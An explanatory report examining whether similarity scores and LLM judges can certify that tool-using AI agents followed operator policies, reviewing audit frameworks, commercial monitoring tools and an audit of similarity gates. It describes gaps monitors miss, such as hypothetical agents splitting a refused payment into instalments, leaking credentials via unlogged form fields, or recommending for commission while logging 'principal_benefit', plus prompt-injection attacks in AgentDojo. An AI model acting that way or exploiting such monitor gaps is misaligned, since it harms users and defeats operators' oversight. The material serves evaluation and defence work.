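# Can semantic similarity or LLM judges certify that an AI agent followed a policy?

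## What would it take to certify that an agent followed a policy?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions that search a shop, edit a file or send a payment. The companies that run agents, called operators, usually write rules in ordinary language for what the agents may and may not do, and they keep logs of what the agents did. Nobody can read every log from thousands of runs, so operators use software to compare the logs with the rules. One inexpensive method scores how similar the log's text is to the rule's text. Another gives both texts to a second language model, known as an LLM judge, and asks for a verdict. Some products already issue such verdicts. Whether anyone should rely on them depends on what "the agent complied" has to establish.

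Shopping agents are a useful example because people now trust them with real money. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, buy things for some US subscribers. Steele reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, a payment token replaces the card details, so the agent shops without seeing the card.

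Suppose the operator of a simpler agent, with no face scan or token, makes three promises, each of which is a policy clause. The agent must ask before it spends more than $100. It must never share the user's credentials, such as passwords and card numbers. It must recommend what serves the user.

Suppose a user wants an office chair. The agent calls a search tool, opens three of the results, tells the user that a $139 chair looks right, and asks whether to buy it. The user agrees. The agent then calls the payment tool with the argument "139", and the shop's system returns an order number. The stored record of these steps is called the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) defines the trace as the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, and leaves out the model's internal reasoning. Other definitions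 also include any reasoning the model wrote down.

### The record, the reading and the application

Suppose a checker passes the chair purchase as compliant. For that verdict to be valid, the trace must faithfully record what happened, someone must have read the clause correctly, and the checker must have applied that reading correctly to the trace. If any of these conditions fails, the verdict is invalid, even if the purchase did comply.

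Records of a run can be misleading or incomplete for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Information can also be lost when someone prepares the trace for the checker. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check stored runs against new policies. On one benchmark, the text given to the models left out the tool calls from every GPT-4o run, which made up half the set. Even an accurate model cannot check a payment call that is missing from the text it receives.

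Certifying that an agent followed a policy requires deciding what the policy means. Under a $100 spending limit, it may be unclear whether a $95 chair with $12 shipping is allowed, whether two $60 orders on the same afternoon count together, or whether a payment that the bank declines counts as spending. For cases like the last one, Nagarajan and colleagues chose a rule: the scripts that produced their correct answers counted a forbidden action only if the tool call succeeded. They also dropped two policies because the wording was ambiguous. In another part of the study, they set a purchase limit one cent above or one cent below the largest total in a run, which reverses the correct verdict on the same run. A decent test for a clause is whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict, which is the test Anthropic recommends for test tasks in general. A clause such as "Recommend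 what serves the user" would probably fail this test.

A check can fail because a program misapplies the rule to the record. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. Their program looked for approvals by matching fragments of tool names, but one fragment, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The program also mistook some read-only lookups for approvals or financial actions. After they fixed both errors, without changing the recorded runs or the rules, the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

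### What settles a clause

Some clauses can be checked from a single argument of a single call. If a policy limits each payment to $100, the checker only has to compare the payment amount with $100. If the limit applies to the day's total, the checker also needs the earlier payments. *Towards Policy-Compliant Agents* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping run in which the alcohol breaks a rule by itself, while the other items are each acceptable but together exceed a $200 budget.

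Other clauses turn on the order of events. The duty to ask first has this form:

$$\forall p:\ \text{pay}(p) \wedge \text{amount}(p) > 100 \ \rightarrow\ \text{the user approved } p \text{ earlier}$$

In words, every payment *p* above $100 needs an earlier approval of that same payment. The last part matters. The most generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues ask only for some approval earlier in the run, and under such a rule a user's yes to the chair would also license a television. Their worked example is a run with four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. The rule raises no alarm because the confirmation comes before the deletion. (The program inferred the approval from the name of the tool, which is rather thin evidence that a person approved anything.)

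The end result cannot show whether the agent followed a clause about order, because the chair arrives whether or not the agent asked first. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a formal language for such rules, gives the example of a medical agent that skips a required check for contraindications. The agent has not done the job correctly, even if its recommendation is correct.

The third promise needs a judgement because no field in the log records what is in the user's interest. Kekatos and colleagues classify policies by whether they depend on the current call, on data from earlier in the run, on a time window, or on the meaning of free text. Their method cannot check the last kind.

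A program can decide some of a policy's conditions from logs, but others are subjective and need a person to judge them. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) examined how many conditions of each kind appear in the 84 clauses of the US HIPAA privacy rule that govern the transmission of health information. One clause, for example, lets a hospital send a patient's data to the police if the hospital believes that the death was suspicious, which is a subjective condition. They estimated that a program could settle every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Lawyers wrote these rules with some care, so a program is unlikely to be able to check more of a policy like an operator's promise to serve the user.

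Such clauses are hard to certify partly because they concern purpose. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) describe a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician also owns. The referral may serve the treatment or the physician's profit, and the log may be identical in both cases. They propose modeling the physician as a planner and checking whether the logged actions match any course of action that a person pursuing only treatment might choose. If there is no match, the physician broke the rule. Otherwise, the auditor learns only that the physician acted as someone with the permitted purpose might have acted, and Tschantz et al. call proof of compliance "practically impossible". Similarly, when a shopping agent recommends the best chair and its seller pays the operator a commission, the log may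 not show whether the agent chose it for the customer's benefit or for the commission.

The wording of the rule can reverse this asymmetry. If the rule says that actions must *not* be for profit, an auditor can prove compliance by showing that the log fits no profit-seeking plan, but cannot prove a violation from the log. Both results assume that the auditor has a good model of the available options and that the auditee plans optimally, which is doubtful for a language model.

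### Why a prohibition needs the whole record

To certify that an agent followed the rule "never share credentials", a checker has to review everything the agent sent to anyone, by any route, and someone has to confirm that the log includes all of it. One log entry is enough to prove a violation, but compliance depends on every action in the run, including unlogged ones. If the harness (the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls) records payments but not the text the agent types into web forms, the checker can't rule out that the agent entered a password in a form, even if the log shows no violations.

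Garg and colleagues designed their method for incomplete logs. They treat a log as assigning true, false or unknown to each elementary statement, such as "this party sent this message at this time". A log may lack subjective facts, facts about the future, or facts stored in another system. It may also lack whole moments of the past. A rule containing "always" or "never" covers every past state, so its truth value stays unknown if the log does not establish which states there were. Their algorithm returns the part of the policy it could not decide, which can then be checked by a person or against a fuller log. They also proved that adding information never changes a verdict already reached, provided the existing log entries are true.

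Many checkers cannot return "unknown" as a verdict. A checker that treats every unrecorded event as one that never happened will pass an agent that leaked a password through an unlogged channel. It will also flag an agent that asked before paying, if the harness didn't record the user's answer. The second error is easy to find in AgentDojo, whose traces contain no approval events and so can't show whether an agent asked first. On these traces, the generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues can only flag risky types of action. They flagged 36 of 123 GPT-4o runs that involved no attack. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to move money, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

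### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what has to be true of an agent system before an audit after the fact can give a verdict that stands up. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s,\ c,\ \nu,\ r,\ \sigma)$$

where *s* is the action under audit, *c* the context in which it took place, *ν* the finding (comply or violate), *r* whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* the guarantee that protects the record. Each slot has its own condition.

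Action recoverability, the condition for *s*, requires the log to contain enough detail to reconstruct the action. An entry that records the payment tool call but not the amount covers the action without making it recoverable. Lifecycle coverage, the condition for *c*, requires the log to include retries, refusals, approvals and hand-offs. If the payment tool had refused the $139 and the agent had then paid in two instalments of $69.50, a log with only the two successful payments would show no sign of wrongdoing.

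For *ν* the condition is policy checkability, which means that the record must contain the fields the rule depends on. Nian and colleagues allow three results: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that if a rule needs a certain field and no relevant entry has it, the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains. Whoever designs the log format therefore limits which rules anyone can check later.

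Responsibility attribution, for *r*, requires the full chain from the user through the agent to any sub-agent, add-on or outside service that acted. Evidence integrity, for *σ*, requires protecting the record against later changes, for instance with digital signatures. The paper calls a system with all five properties auditable. Auditing means reconstructing and checking what happened. It makes accountability possible, which means that someone can determine whether the system complied and who was responsible if it did not.

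Most of this concerns the record rather than the reading of the clause, because the framework covers only "structural" policies, rules already in a form a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The shopping agent's duty to ask fits well, but its promise to serve the user does not, and the authors list rules of that sort as an open problem. They also have not yet run a complete audit, with all five conditions, on a single deployed system.

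### Evidence, verification and certification

Traces, bank statements, similarity scores and judges' opinions are all evidence about whether an agent followed a policy. Even weak evidence can be useful, but verification requires more. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines verification as confirming, by objective evidence, the truth of a claim that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and applies the term to events that have already occurred. It uses "validation" for confirming that a claim is plausible for some intended use. A score that shows only that an agent's log resembles a compliant agent's log makes compliance plausible at most.

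Certification requires an independent party. NIST's *Certification*, an entry in the US standards agency's lexicon, defines it as a procedure by which a third party gives written assurance of conformity to specific requirements. If an operator runs a judge over its own logs and publishes the result, ISO/IEC would call that a declaration at best, even if the operator hired a consultant it controls to do the work. Independence also comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, ranks audits by level of assurance, and at the lowest level the auditor still relies heavily on formal statements by the company's staff.

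These definitions do not mention error rates, but a machine that grades thousands of runs will get some wrong, and anyone who relies on its verdicts needs to know how many. In this report, certifying therefore means giving a verdict that others may rely on, with a known bound on how often such verdicts are wrong.

### Counting a checker's errors

Take an invented checker and 1,000 runs of the shopping agent, 50 of which really broke a clause.

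| | Real violation | Compliant run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Checker passes it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The checker missed 10 violations and raised 95 false alarms. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real violations that it flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of compliant runs that it passes (855 of 950, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real violations (40 of 135, or about 30%). An operator who vouched for all 865 passed runs would be wrong about 10 of them.

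Plain accuracy flatters such a checker. It is right in 895 cases of 1,000, but a program that passes everything would be right in 950. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement between checker and truth (0.895), and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if the checker had assigned the same number of flags at random (0.8285). Kappa is about 0.39, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers use the same formula to measure agreement between two human raters, or between a judge and a human.

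Some checkers return a score instead of a yes or no. For example, the models in Nagarajan and colleagues rate suspicion from 1 to 10. The usual measure for such scores is the AUROC (often just AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant run, with ties counting half. If two violations score 9 and 4, and three compliant runs score 6, 3 and 2, the violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC means some threshold might work well, but the operator still has to choose one, and the number of missed violations depends on that choice.

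In these figures and throughout this report, "positive" means "violation". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead defines sensitivity as the chance that a judge recognises a *correct* answer. In one of its examples, a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. If "incorrect" stands for "broke the rule", the same judge has a sensitivity of 70% under this report's convention, meaning it misses 30% of violations.

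## How do existing tools turn a log into a compliance verdict?

The shopping agent's three promises closely match a sample file in *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, an open-source log format and checker for agents from the software company Mnemom. Mnemom calls the file an Alignment Card. The operator uses it to list the values the agent declares, the actions it may take alone, the actions it must never take, and when it must first escalate to a human. The sample agent declares the value "principal_benefit", where the principal is the person it works for. It may search, compare and recommend alone, must escalate when "purchase_value > 100", and must never share credentials or subscribe to services.

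A programmer then adds one line above a function in the agent's code, and the software records a trace entry for each decision that function makes. A checker compares the entry with the card in five ways. It looks for the action on the permitted list and on the forbidden list, determines whether the agent made any required escalation, and compares the values cited in the entry with those on the card. It also computes a similarity score between the trace and the card, from 0 to 1.

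### The chair purchase, field by field

The sample card doesn't permit purchases at all, so suppose the operator adds "purchase" to the permitted actions. For the $139 chair, an entry with the same fields as Mnemom's sample would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry for the chair | What the structural checks compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Action name | purchase | The permitted and forbidden lists |
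| Alternatives considered | Chair A, 0.85; chair B, 0.72, sponsored | Nothing |
| Reasoning for the choice | A scored higher and B is sponsored | Nothing |
| Values applied | principal_benefit | The declared values |
| Escalation | Evaluated: yes. Required: yes. Reason: over the limit | The escalation rule |

Every entry in the middle column comes from the agent's side, meaning either the model itself or the code its operator wrote around it.

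The sample has no field for the price or the user's answer because it records a recommendation, which needs neither. If a purchase entry had only the sample's fields, the checker couldn't compare $139 with $100 and would have to rely on the agent's own statement that escalation was required. Nian and colleagues' condition of policy checkability would then fail, and the operator would have to add the amount and the approval to the log format before anyone could check the promise.

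Checking the promise about credentials depends on matching names. An entry on the card matches an action if the action's name is identical to the whole entry or to the part before a colon, so "exec: execute shell commands" covers an action called "exec". If the agent types the user's password into a form on a dubious website and the log records this as "fill_form", the action doesn't match "share_credentials". The operator of a shopping agent has probably permitted form-filling, so the name checks would miss the leak.

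The checker tests the promise to serve the user by comparing one label with another. An agent that picks a chair because the seller pays a commission still passes the value check if it writes "principal_benefit" in its log.

### What the similarity score adds

The similarity score might flag some of these cases, but it can't make a trace fail. If a trace passes the structural checks but scores below 0.50, the checker adds a warning, which the software lists separately from violations. Mnemom's example of a successful check prints "Verified" beside a similarity of 0.82, which an operator could easily mistake for 82% compliance.

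Mnemom's README gives no reason for choosing 0.50 and no error rate at that threshold, but it links to a separate calibration note on how the thresholds were derived. The READMEs for releases 0.4.0 and 0.6.2 give the same number. An online playground lets users move the thresholds and watch the results change, but a useful threshold has to come from runs whose correct verdicts are already known.

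Mnemom describes AAP as making agent behavior "more observable, not more guaranteed", and warns that an agent can produce perfect traces while acting against its principal's interests. A verified trace is consistent with the card, but the card may be bad and the outcome may still have harmed the user. The traces also only sample decision points, and significant reasoning may happen between them. This limit matters most for prohibitions, because checking that an agent never did something requires the whole record.

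### When a second model writes the trace

Mnemom also runs a hosted gateway that operators can use to route an agent's calls to its model. The gateway's software extracts the agent's written reasoning from the responses, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, analyzes the decisions. The software then builds the traces from this analysis and runs the AAP checks on them.

The agent no longer fills in its own record, which is an improvement, but the fields now hold another model's interpretation, and an error there carries through to the verdict. If Haiku mistakes a purchase for a recommendation, the code will apply the rules correctly to the wrong action. Mnemom doesn't store the prompts and responses. This protects users' privacy, but an auditor who has only Mnemom's records can't compare a trace with the original conversation.

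The gateway also applies a companion protocol, Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol (AIP)* (2026). AAP typically checks an action 30 to 60 seconds after it happens, when the payment has already gone out. AIP runs between the agent's turns and takes about two seconds. A language model reads the agent's latest reasoning, along with a summary of the card, a list of hard limits and concerns, and the results of recent checks. It returns one of three verdicts: clear, review needed or boundary violation. Mnemom acknowledges that sophisticated adversarial text can fool this model.

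After a bad verdict, the gateway by default only records the violation. In "nudge" mode, it adds feedback to the agent's next request. In "enforce" mode, it blocks the request, or falls back to a nudge if the response is streaming.

Some models don't expose their reasoning, so AIP has nothing to analyze. Mnemom issues a "synthetic clear verdict" for these cases, whereas Nian and colleagues' scheme would treat them as undecidable. Because a case is also labeled "clear" when the judge has read the reasoning and found nothing wrong, a count of "clear" verdicts across both kinds of agent will include runs that nobody checked.

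### Checking a call before it runs

Google Cloud offers a check that runs before an agent acts. An administrator writes rules, which Google calls semantic governance policies, in plain English and applies each one to all of an agent's tools or to a single tool. A rule can refer to a parameter by name, as in "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less."

When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response. The gateway uses the agent's identity to look up the rules and sends them to a policy engine with the proposed call and the chat history. The engine also considers the user's current prompt and the list of available tools. A language model reads the rules as written, with no translation into code, and returns ALLOW or DENY. After a DENY, the agent receives a message with the reason in place of the tool call, so it can explain the refusal to the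 user.

The engine checks whether each call fits what the user wanted and whether it obeys the administrator's rules, and denies the call if it fails either test. For example, if the user asked for a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email, perhaps because it read a message with malicious instructions, the engine denies the call. If a rule bars automatic refunds above $75, the engine denies an $89 refund even though the customer asked for it. Administrators can turn off the user-intent test and enforce only the rules.

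This design suits the chair purchase better than Mnemom's sample trace does. The engine reads 139 from the proposed call rather than from the agent's description of it, and it can look for the user's "yes" in the chat history. But an ALLOW is a verdict on a proposal, so an auditor would still need a record of the outcome. The engine also has no verdict for unclear cases. If the history doesn't make clear whether the user approved this chair or a cheaper one, the engine still has to allow or deny the call.

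Using a language model to compare a refund with $80 is also a little odd, because a line of code can do it and give the same answer every time. A language model makes more sense for rules that are hard to write as code. Google presents the policies as an addition to access controls, rate limits and network security, which it says remain essential.

### The parts of a judge prompt

NVIDIA's *Compliance integrity evaluation* includes the full text that its tool sends to an LLM judge. The tool tests a model against a policy, using prompts that the tester supplies. The policy is a file of rules grouped into sections, and each rule has an identifier, a definition and optional examples. The tool sends each prompt to the model, then gives the prompt and the response to the judge.

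The judge's prompt has five parts, in this order:

1. The task: evaluate a prompt and its response against a policy.
2. The text of the policy.
3. A rule for combining results: one non-compliant section makes the whole pair non-compliant.
4. The format of the answer: a status and a reason for each section, then an overall verdict and a brief summary, all in a form that a program can read.
5. The prompt and response to evaluate.

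The software then reports a compliance rate, the percentage of responses that the judge found compliant.

Small choices in such a prompt can change the results, including the rule for combining section verdicts. If a response fails when any of a policy's ten sections is flagged, and the judge wrongly flags each section 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of fully compliant responses will fail (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>). The same model would look worse under a policy with more sections.

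In NVIDIA's sample output, the status comes before the reason. Language models generate text in order, so unless the judge reasons before it answers, it produces the status first and then a justification for it. The format also doesn't require the judge to quote the passage that led to the verdict, so a human reviewer has to find it.

Prompts to which no rule applies can also inflate the compliance rate. In the sample output, the judge marks a section "NOT_APPLICABLE" and the response as a whole "COMPLIANT". Suppose a tester uses 100 prompts, a rule applies to only 10 of them, and the model breaks a rule in 5 of those 10. With a perfect judge, the compliance rate would be 95%, even though the model broke a rule half the time when one applied.

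NVIDIA has no official judge for this task. It recommends a strong one because the judge's assessment directly affects the score. But one of its sample commands uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, as both the model under test and the judge. NVIDIA says the small judge is only meant to get users started. Still, a compliance rate means little unless the report also names the judge.

The biggest limitation for agents is that the judge receives only a prompt and a response, with no tool calls. NVIDIA also strongly recommends removing any written reasoning before judging. The text of the response is enough to check the style rules in NVIDIA's example, such as avoiding modern slang. But if the shopping agent answers "I've ordered the chair you approved", the judge has no record of the payment.

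### Scoring the words and logging the calls

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that checks both what an agent says and what it does. It sends test messages to the agent, some of them just outside the agent's declared job. If the job is to report current weather, for example, a test message might be "How much snow did Boston get last winter?", which is about weather but needs historical data. An LLM judge rates the reply from 0.0 to 1.0 against a rubric, and the software separately looks up which tools the agent called.

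AgentTrust compares those calls with a baseline built from the tools the agent actually uses on questions within its job. Red Hat prefers this to relying on what the agent's card declares. The baseline is good for detecting unusual behavior, but it records what the agent usually does rather than what it has committed to do. If an agent routinely calls a tool it shouldn't use, that tool becomes part of the baseline.

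Other tools use similarity without a judge. *Black-box Persona Drift Detection for Production LLM Agents* presents a monitor that compares each user prompt with two sets of short texts, one describing desired kinds of work and the other describing mistakes the user has flagged. It subtracts one similarity from the other and labels the result "aligned", "neutral" or "deviation". The monitor then passes the label to the agent's model, which may work well as a reminder. But the label is very weak evidence of compliance, because the monitor scores the user's request before the agent has acted on it.

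### The systems side by side

The systems differ most in how close their evidence is to the action. Google's engine reads the proposed call and AgentTrust reads logged calls, while the others work from descriptions, reasoning or conversation. Google's overview, NVIDIA's guide and Mnemom's READMEs don't give figures for how many violations their checkers miss, so a customer who needs that number would have to measure it on runs where the violations are already known.

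| System | What it reads | Who wrote that | What decides | When | What the developers promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemom, AAP | Decision trace and card | The agent's side | Code; a low similarity score adds a warning | After the action | Consistency with the card |
| Mnemom, AIP | The agent's reasoning | The agent's model | An LLM | Between turns | Detection of problems, with no guarantee of preventing them |
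| Google Cloud | Proposed call, user's prompt and chat history | The agent's model and the user | An LLM | Before the action | Denial of calls that break a rule or depart from the user's intent |
| NVIDIA | Test prompt and response | The tester and the model under test | An LLM that the tester chooses | After the response | A percentage of compliant responses |
| Red Hat, AgentTrust | Reply and logged tool calls | The agent and the logging software | An LLM's score and a baseline of tool use | After each test message | Detection of agents that go beyond their job |
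| *Black-box Persona Drift Detection for Production LLM Agents* | The user's prompt | The user | Similarity thresholds | Before the agent responds | A signal of drift |

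## What does a similarity score between a log and a policy measure?

Two of the tools described above, Mnemom's checker and the persona-drift monitor, use similarity scores. Developers like them because they take a fraction of a second and cost almost nothing. But being "similar to the policy" can be very different from being "in line with the policy", even though the phrases sound alike. The arithmetic shows why.

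### How the score works

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The list usually has somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand entries. Training adjusts the model so that related texts get lists that point in similar directions. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_db_d}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_d^2}\ \sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_d^2}}$$

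The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Take a toy model with only three numbers. The first stands for how much the text is about payments, the second for how much it is about consent, and the third is positive if the agent must ask and negative if it must not. (The numbers in a real embedding rarely have meanings that anyone can name.) The rule "Ask the user before paying more than $100" gets (3, 1, 1). Its reversal, "Don't ask the user before paying more than $100", gets (3, 1, −1), and the score between them is

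$$\frac{9+1-1}{\sqrt{11}\ \sqrt{11}}=\frac{9}{11}\approx 0.82$$

The paraphrase "Get the customer's permission and agreement for anything over $100" mentions consent more than the rule does, and gets (1, 2, 1). Its score against the rule is 6/√66, or about 0.74. A checker that accepts everything above 0.80 will accept the reversal and reject the paraphrase. The reversal differs from the rule in only one of the three numbers, and the formula gives that number no special weight.

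Embedding models can score a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with a version that adds "not". Human raters had scored the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negated sentence 0.94. Of the nine models in this example, eight scored the negated sentence higher and one gave a tie.

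That is a single example, and the models did better on a larger set. They scored a close paraphrase above the negated sentence about 77% of the time. But when the paraphrase was replaced with a sentence that human raters considered only roughly similar, the models scored the negated sentence higher in 52% of cases. The second comparison is probably closer to comparing a log with a policy, because logs seldom paraphrase a policy closely.

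*RFCLLM* (2026), which tests how well language models understand network protocols, reports both errors from one grading program with a cut-off of 0.6. The program accepted "Disconnected" as a match for "Connected". It also rejected a full sentence about a client sending a token request to the authorization server, although the reference answer, "Request token from AS", describes the same step.

### Why a compliant log need not resemble the policy

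Cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping the log and the policy doesn't change the score. Compliance isn't symmetric, because it depends on whether the log establishes that the policy was followed. For example, "the agent paid $80" establishes that the agent paid less than $100, but not the reverse.

A bigger problem is that a report of a breach often looks more like the rule than a report of compliance does. If the rule is never to share the user's credentials, the log entry "shared the user's credentials with the seller" repeats most of it, while a compliant run consists of searches and product pages and may never mention credentials. A checker that counts high similarity as compliance gets both runs wrong. Treating high similarity to a prohibition as a sign of a breach helps with these two runs, but it also flags an agent that "declined to share the user's credentials". In all these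 cases, the score mostly measures whether the text is about credentials.

Low scores are ambiguous as well. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares people's and AI models' answers to questions about driving scenes, points out that two answers can score low because they address different questions or because they make opposite claims about the same one. Its developers switched to an LLM judge for this reason. In a policy check, a low score could likewise mean that a step is unrelated to the clause or that it violates the clause.

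Averaging the embeddings of a run's steps, a simple way to score the whole run, can also hide a single violation in a long trace. Suppose 99 of 100 steps have the same embedding and the last one, a forbidden payment, has an embedding at right angles to the others. The cosine between the average and the direction of the 99 harmless steps is 0.99995. If the bad step pointed in exactly the opposite direction, the average would be slightly shorter but still point in the same direction as the harmless steps, so the cosine would be exactly 1.

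Averaging also discards the order of events. "Ask, then pay" and "pay, then ask" contain the same steps and can have the same average. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses embeddings to choose a small but varied set of tests for coding agents. It recovers some information about order by storing the spread of the embeddings and the embeddings of the first, middle and last steps. That may be enough for choosing tests, but it wouldn't show whether an approval at step 38 came before a payment at step 40.

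Similarity scores also often fail to distinguish a correct number from a wrong one. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, for example 20% and 5%. A model was right if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. For three-digit whole numbers, such as those in a $139 chair and a $100 limit, it was 50.6%. Models built on large language models did somewhat better overall than older ones (56% against 51%), and one reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8. Even so, these scores are too unreliable for an operator to use them to decide whether $139 is over the limit.

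### An audit of similarity gates

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits similarity gates, programs that compute the cosine similarity of two texts and act on whether it passes a fixed cut-off. One of them, a "drift guard" in a deployed agent system, decides whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Others decide whether an answer is correct, whether a document is redundant, or whether a stored answer can be reused for a new question. Frias inspected the code at 11 places that looked like such gates and found that nine were, with cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95.

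The audit had to separate a change in meaning from a change in wording. Frias therefore started from an instruction, called the anchor, and compared it with variants of four kinds. If the anchor were "Ask the user before any payment above $100", the variants might look like this (the example is invented):

| | Wording close to the anchor | Wording far from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Ask the user before any purchase above $100. | Get the customer's go-ahead for anything that costs over a hundred dollars. |
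| Opposite decision | Never ask the user before any payment above $100. | Expensive orders can go through without the customer's go-ahead. |

Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on two tasks. The first was to tell whether two hypotheses were really distinct, and the second was to tell whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Each task had ten anchors with four variants each, for 80 pairs in all. Frias matched the amount of shared wording before running any of the models.

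All nine responded strongly to wording, separating close wording from distant wording with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000. To test for meaning, Frias compared variants only within a column of the table, so that differences in wording couldn't reveal which variants reversed the meaning. Here the AUROC is the chance that a reversal scores as less similar to the anchor than a faithful rewrite does, and it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The configuration used in the deployed system got 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

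A gate also needs a cut-off. Frias tested five cut-offs from shipped code or vendors' advice with every configuration on both tasks, for 90 combinations. The best combination reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.700, and the median was 0.525. Accuracy was low partly because the best cut-off for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distantly worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56. The gate can't distinguish the two kinds of pair, so it must use the same cut-off for both.

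The deployed guard did worse. It was meant to flag any rewrite of an instruction whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One scored 0.9608 even though it changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for trial participants who report chest tightness. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, well above the cut-off. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so its results were the same as those of a program that approves everything. Frias then looked for a better cut-off using the test data itself, which gives the guard an unfair advantage, and still found none with a balanced accuracy above 0.58.

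Negation, the classic complaint about embeddings, wasn't the worst kind of change. These are the guard's AUROCs for four kinds, on a first set of texts and on a second set written separately:

| Change to the instruction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changes | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| A negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A constraint disappears | 0.480 | 0.467 |

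A value of 0.000 means that every rewrite that weakened "must" to "should" scored as more similar to the original than any faithful rewrite. For the shopping agent, that edit would turn the duty to ask into advice. The sets had only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, so the individual values are rough.

Frias also ran two common software components at their default settings. Depending on the embedding model, an answer grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, and a filter for redundant documents dropped the disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time. Four components came with test suites, but none of the suites contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings, which may explain how the components got released.

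The audit is small, with only ten pairs per cell, and most of the confidence intervals for individual cells include chance. One annotator supplied the labels, one language model generated the texts (short software and clinical instructions), and Frias examined only one deployed system end to end. The audit's main limitation is that it compares instructions with rewritten instructions and includes no action logs. A score that doesn't separate "withhold" from "administer" in a single sentence seems unlikely to do better on a hundred-step trace, but Frias didn't test that.

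### Why ordinary test sets mislead

People usually reverse an instruction by adding a "not" or swapping a verb, and usually restate one by choosing new words. Frias measured word overlap, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the anchor, and full restatements about 0.06. A test author who doesn't control for overlap will compare reversals that share most of the anchor's words with paraphrases that share few, which are diagonally opposite cells of the table.

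When Frias scored only those two cells, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the other five. Nearly every reversal scored as more faithful than nearly every paraphrase. The same nine configurations had AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815 on the balanced set, so the two-cell result doesn't show that embeddings get meaning backwards in general.

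Frias made the same mistake. Frias initially found that reversing an instruction moved its embedding less than restating it did, in all 180 comparisons. With the amount of shared wording held constant, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, and Frias dropped the claim.

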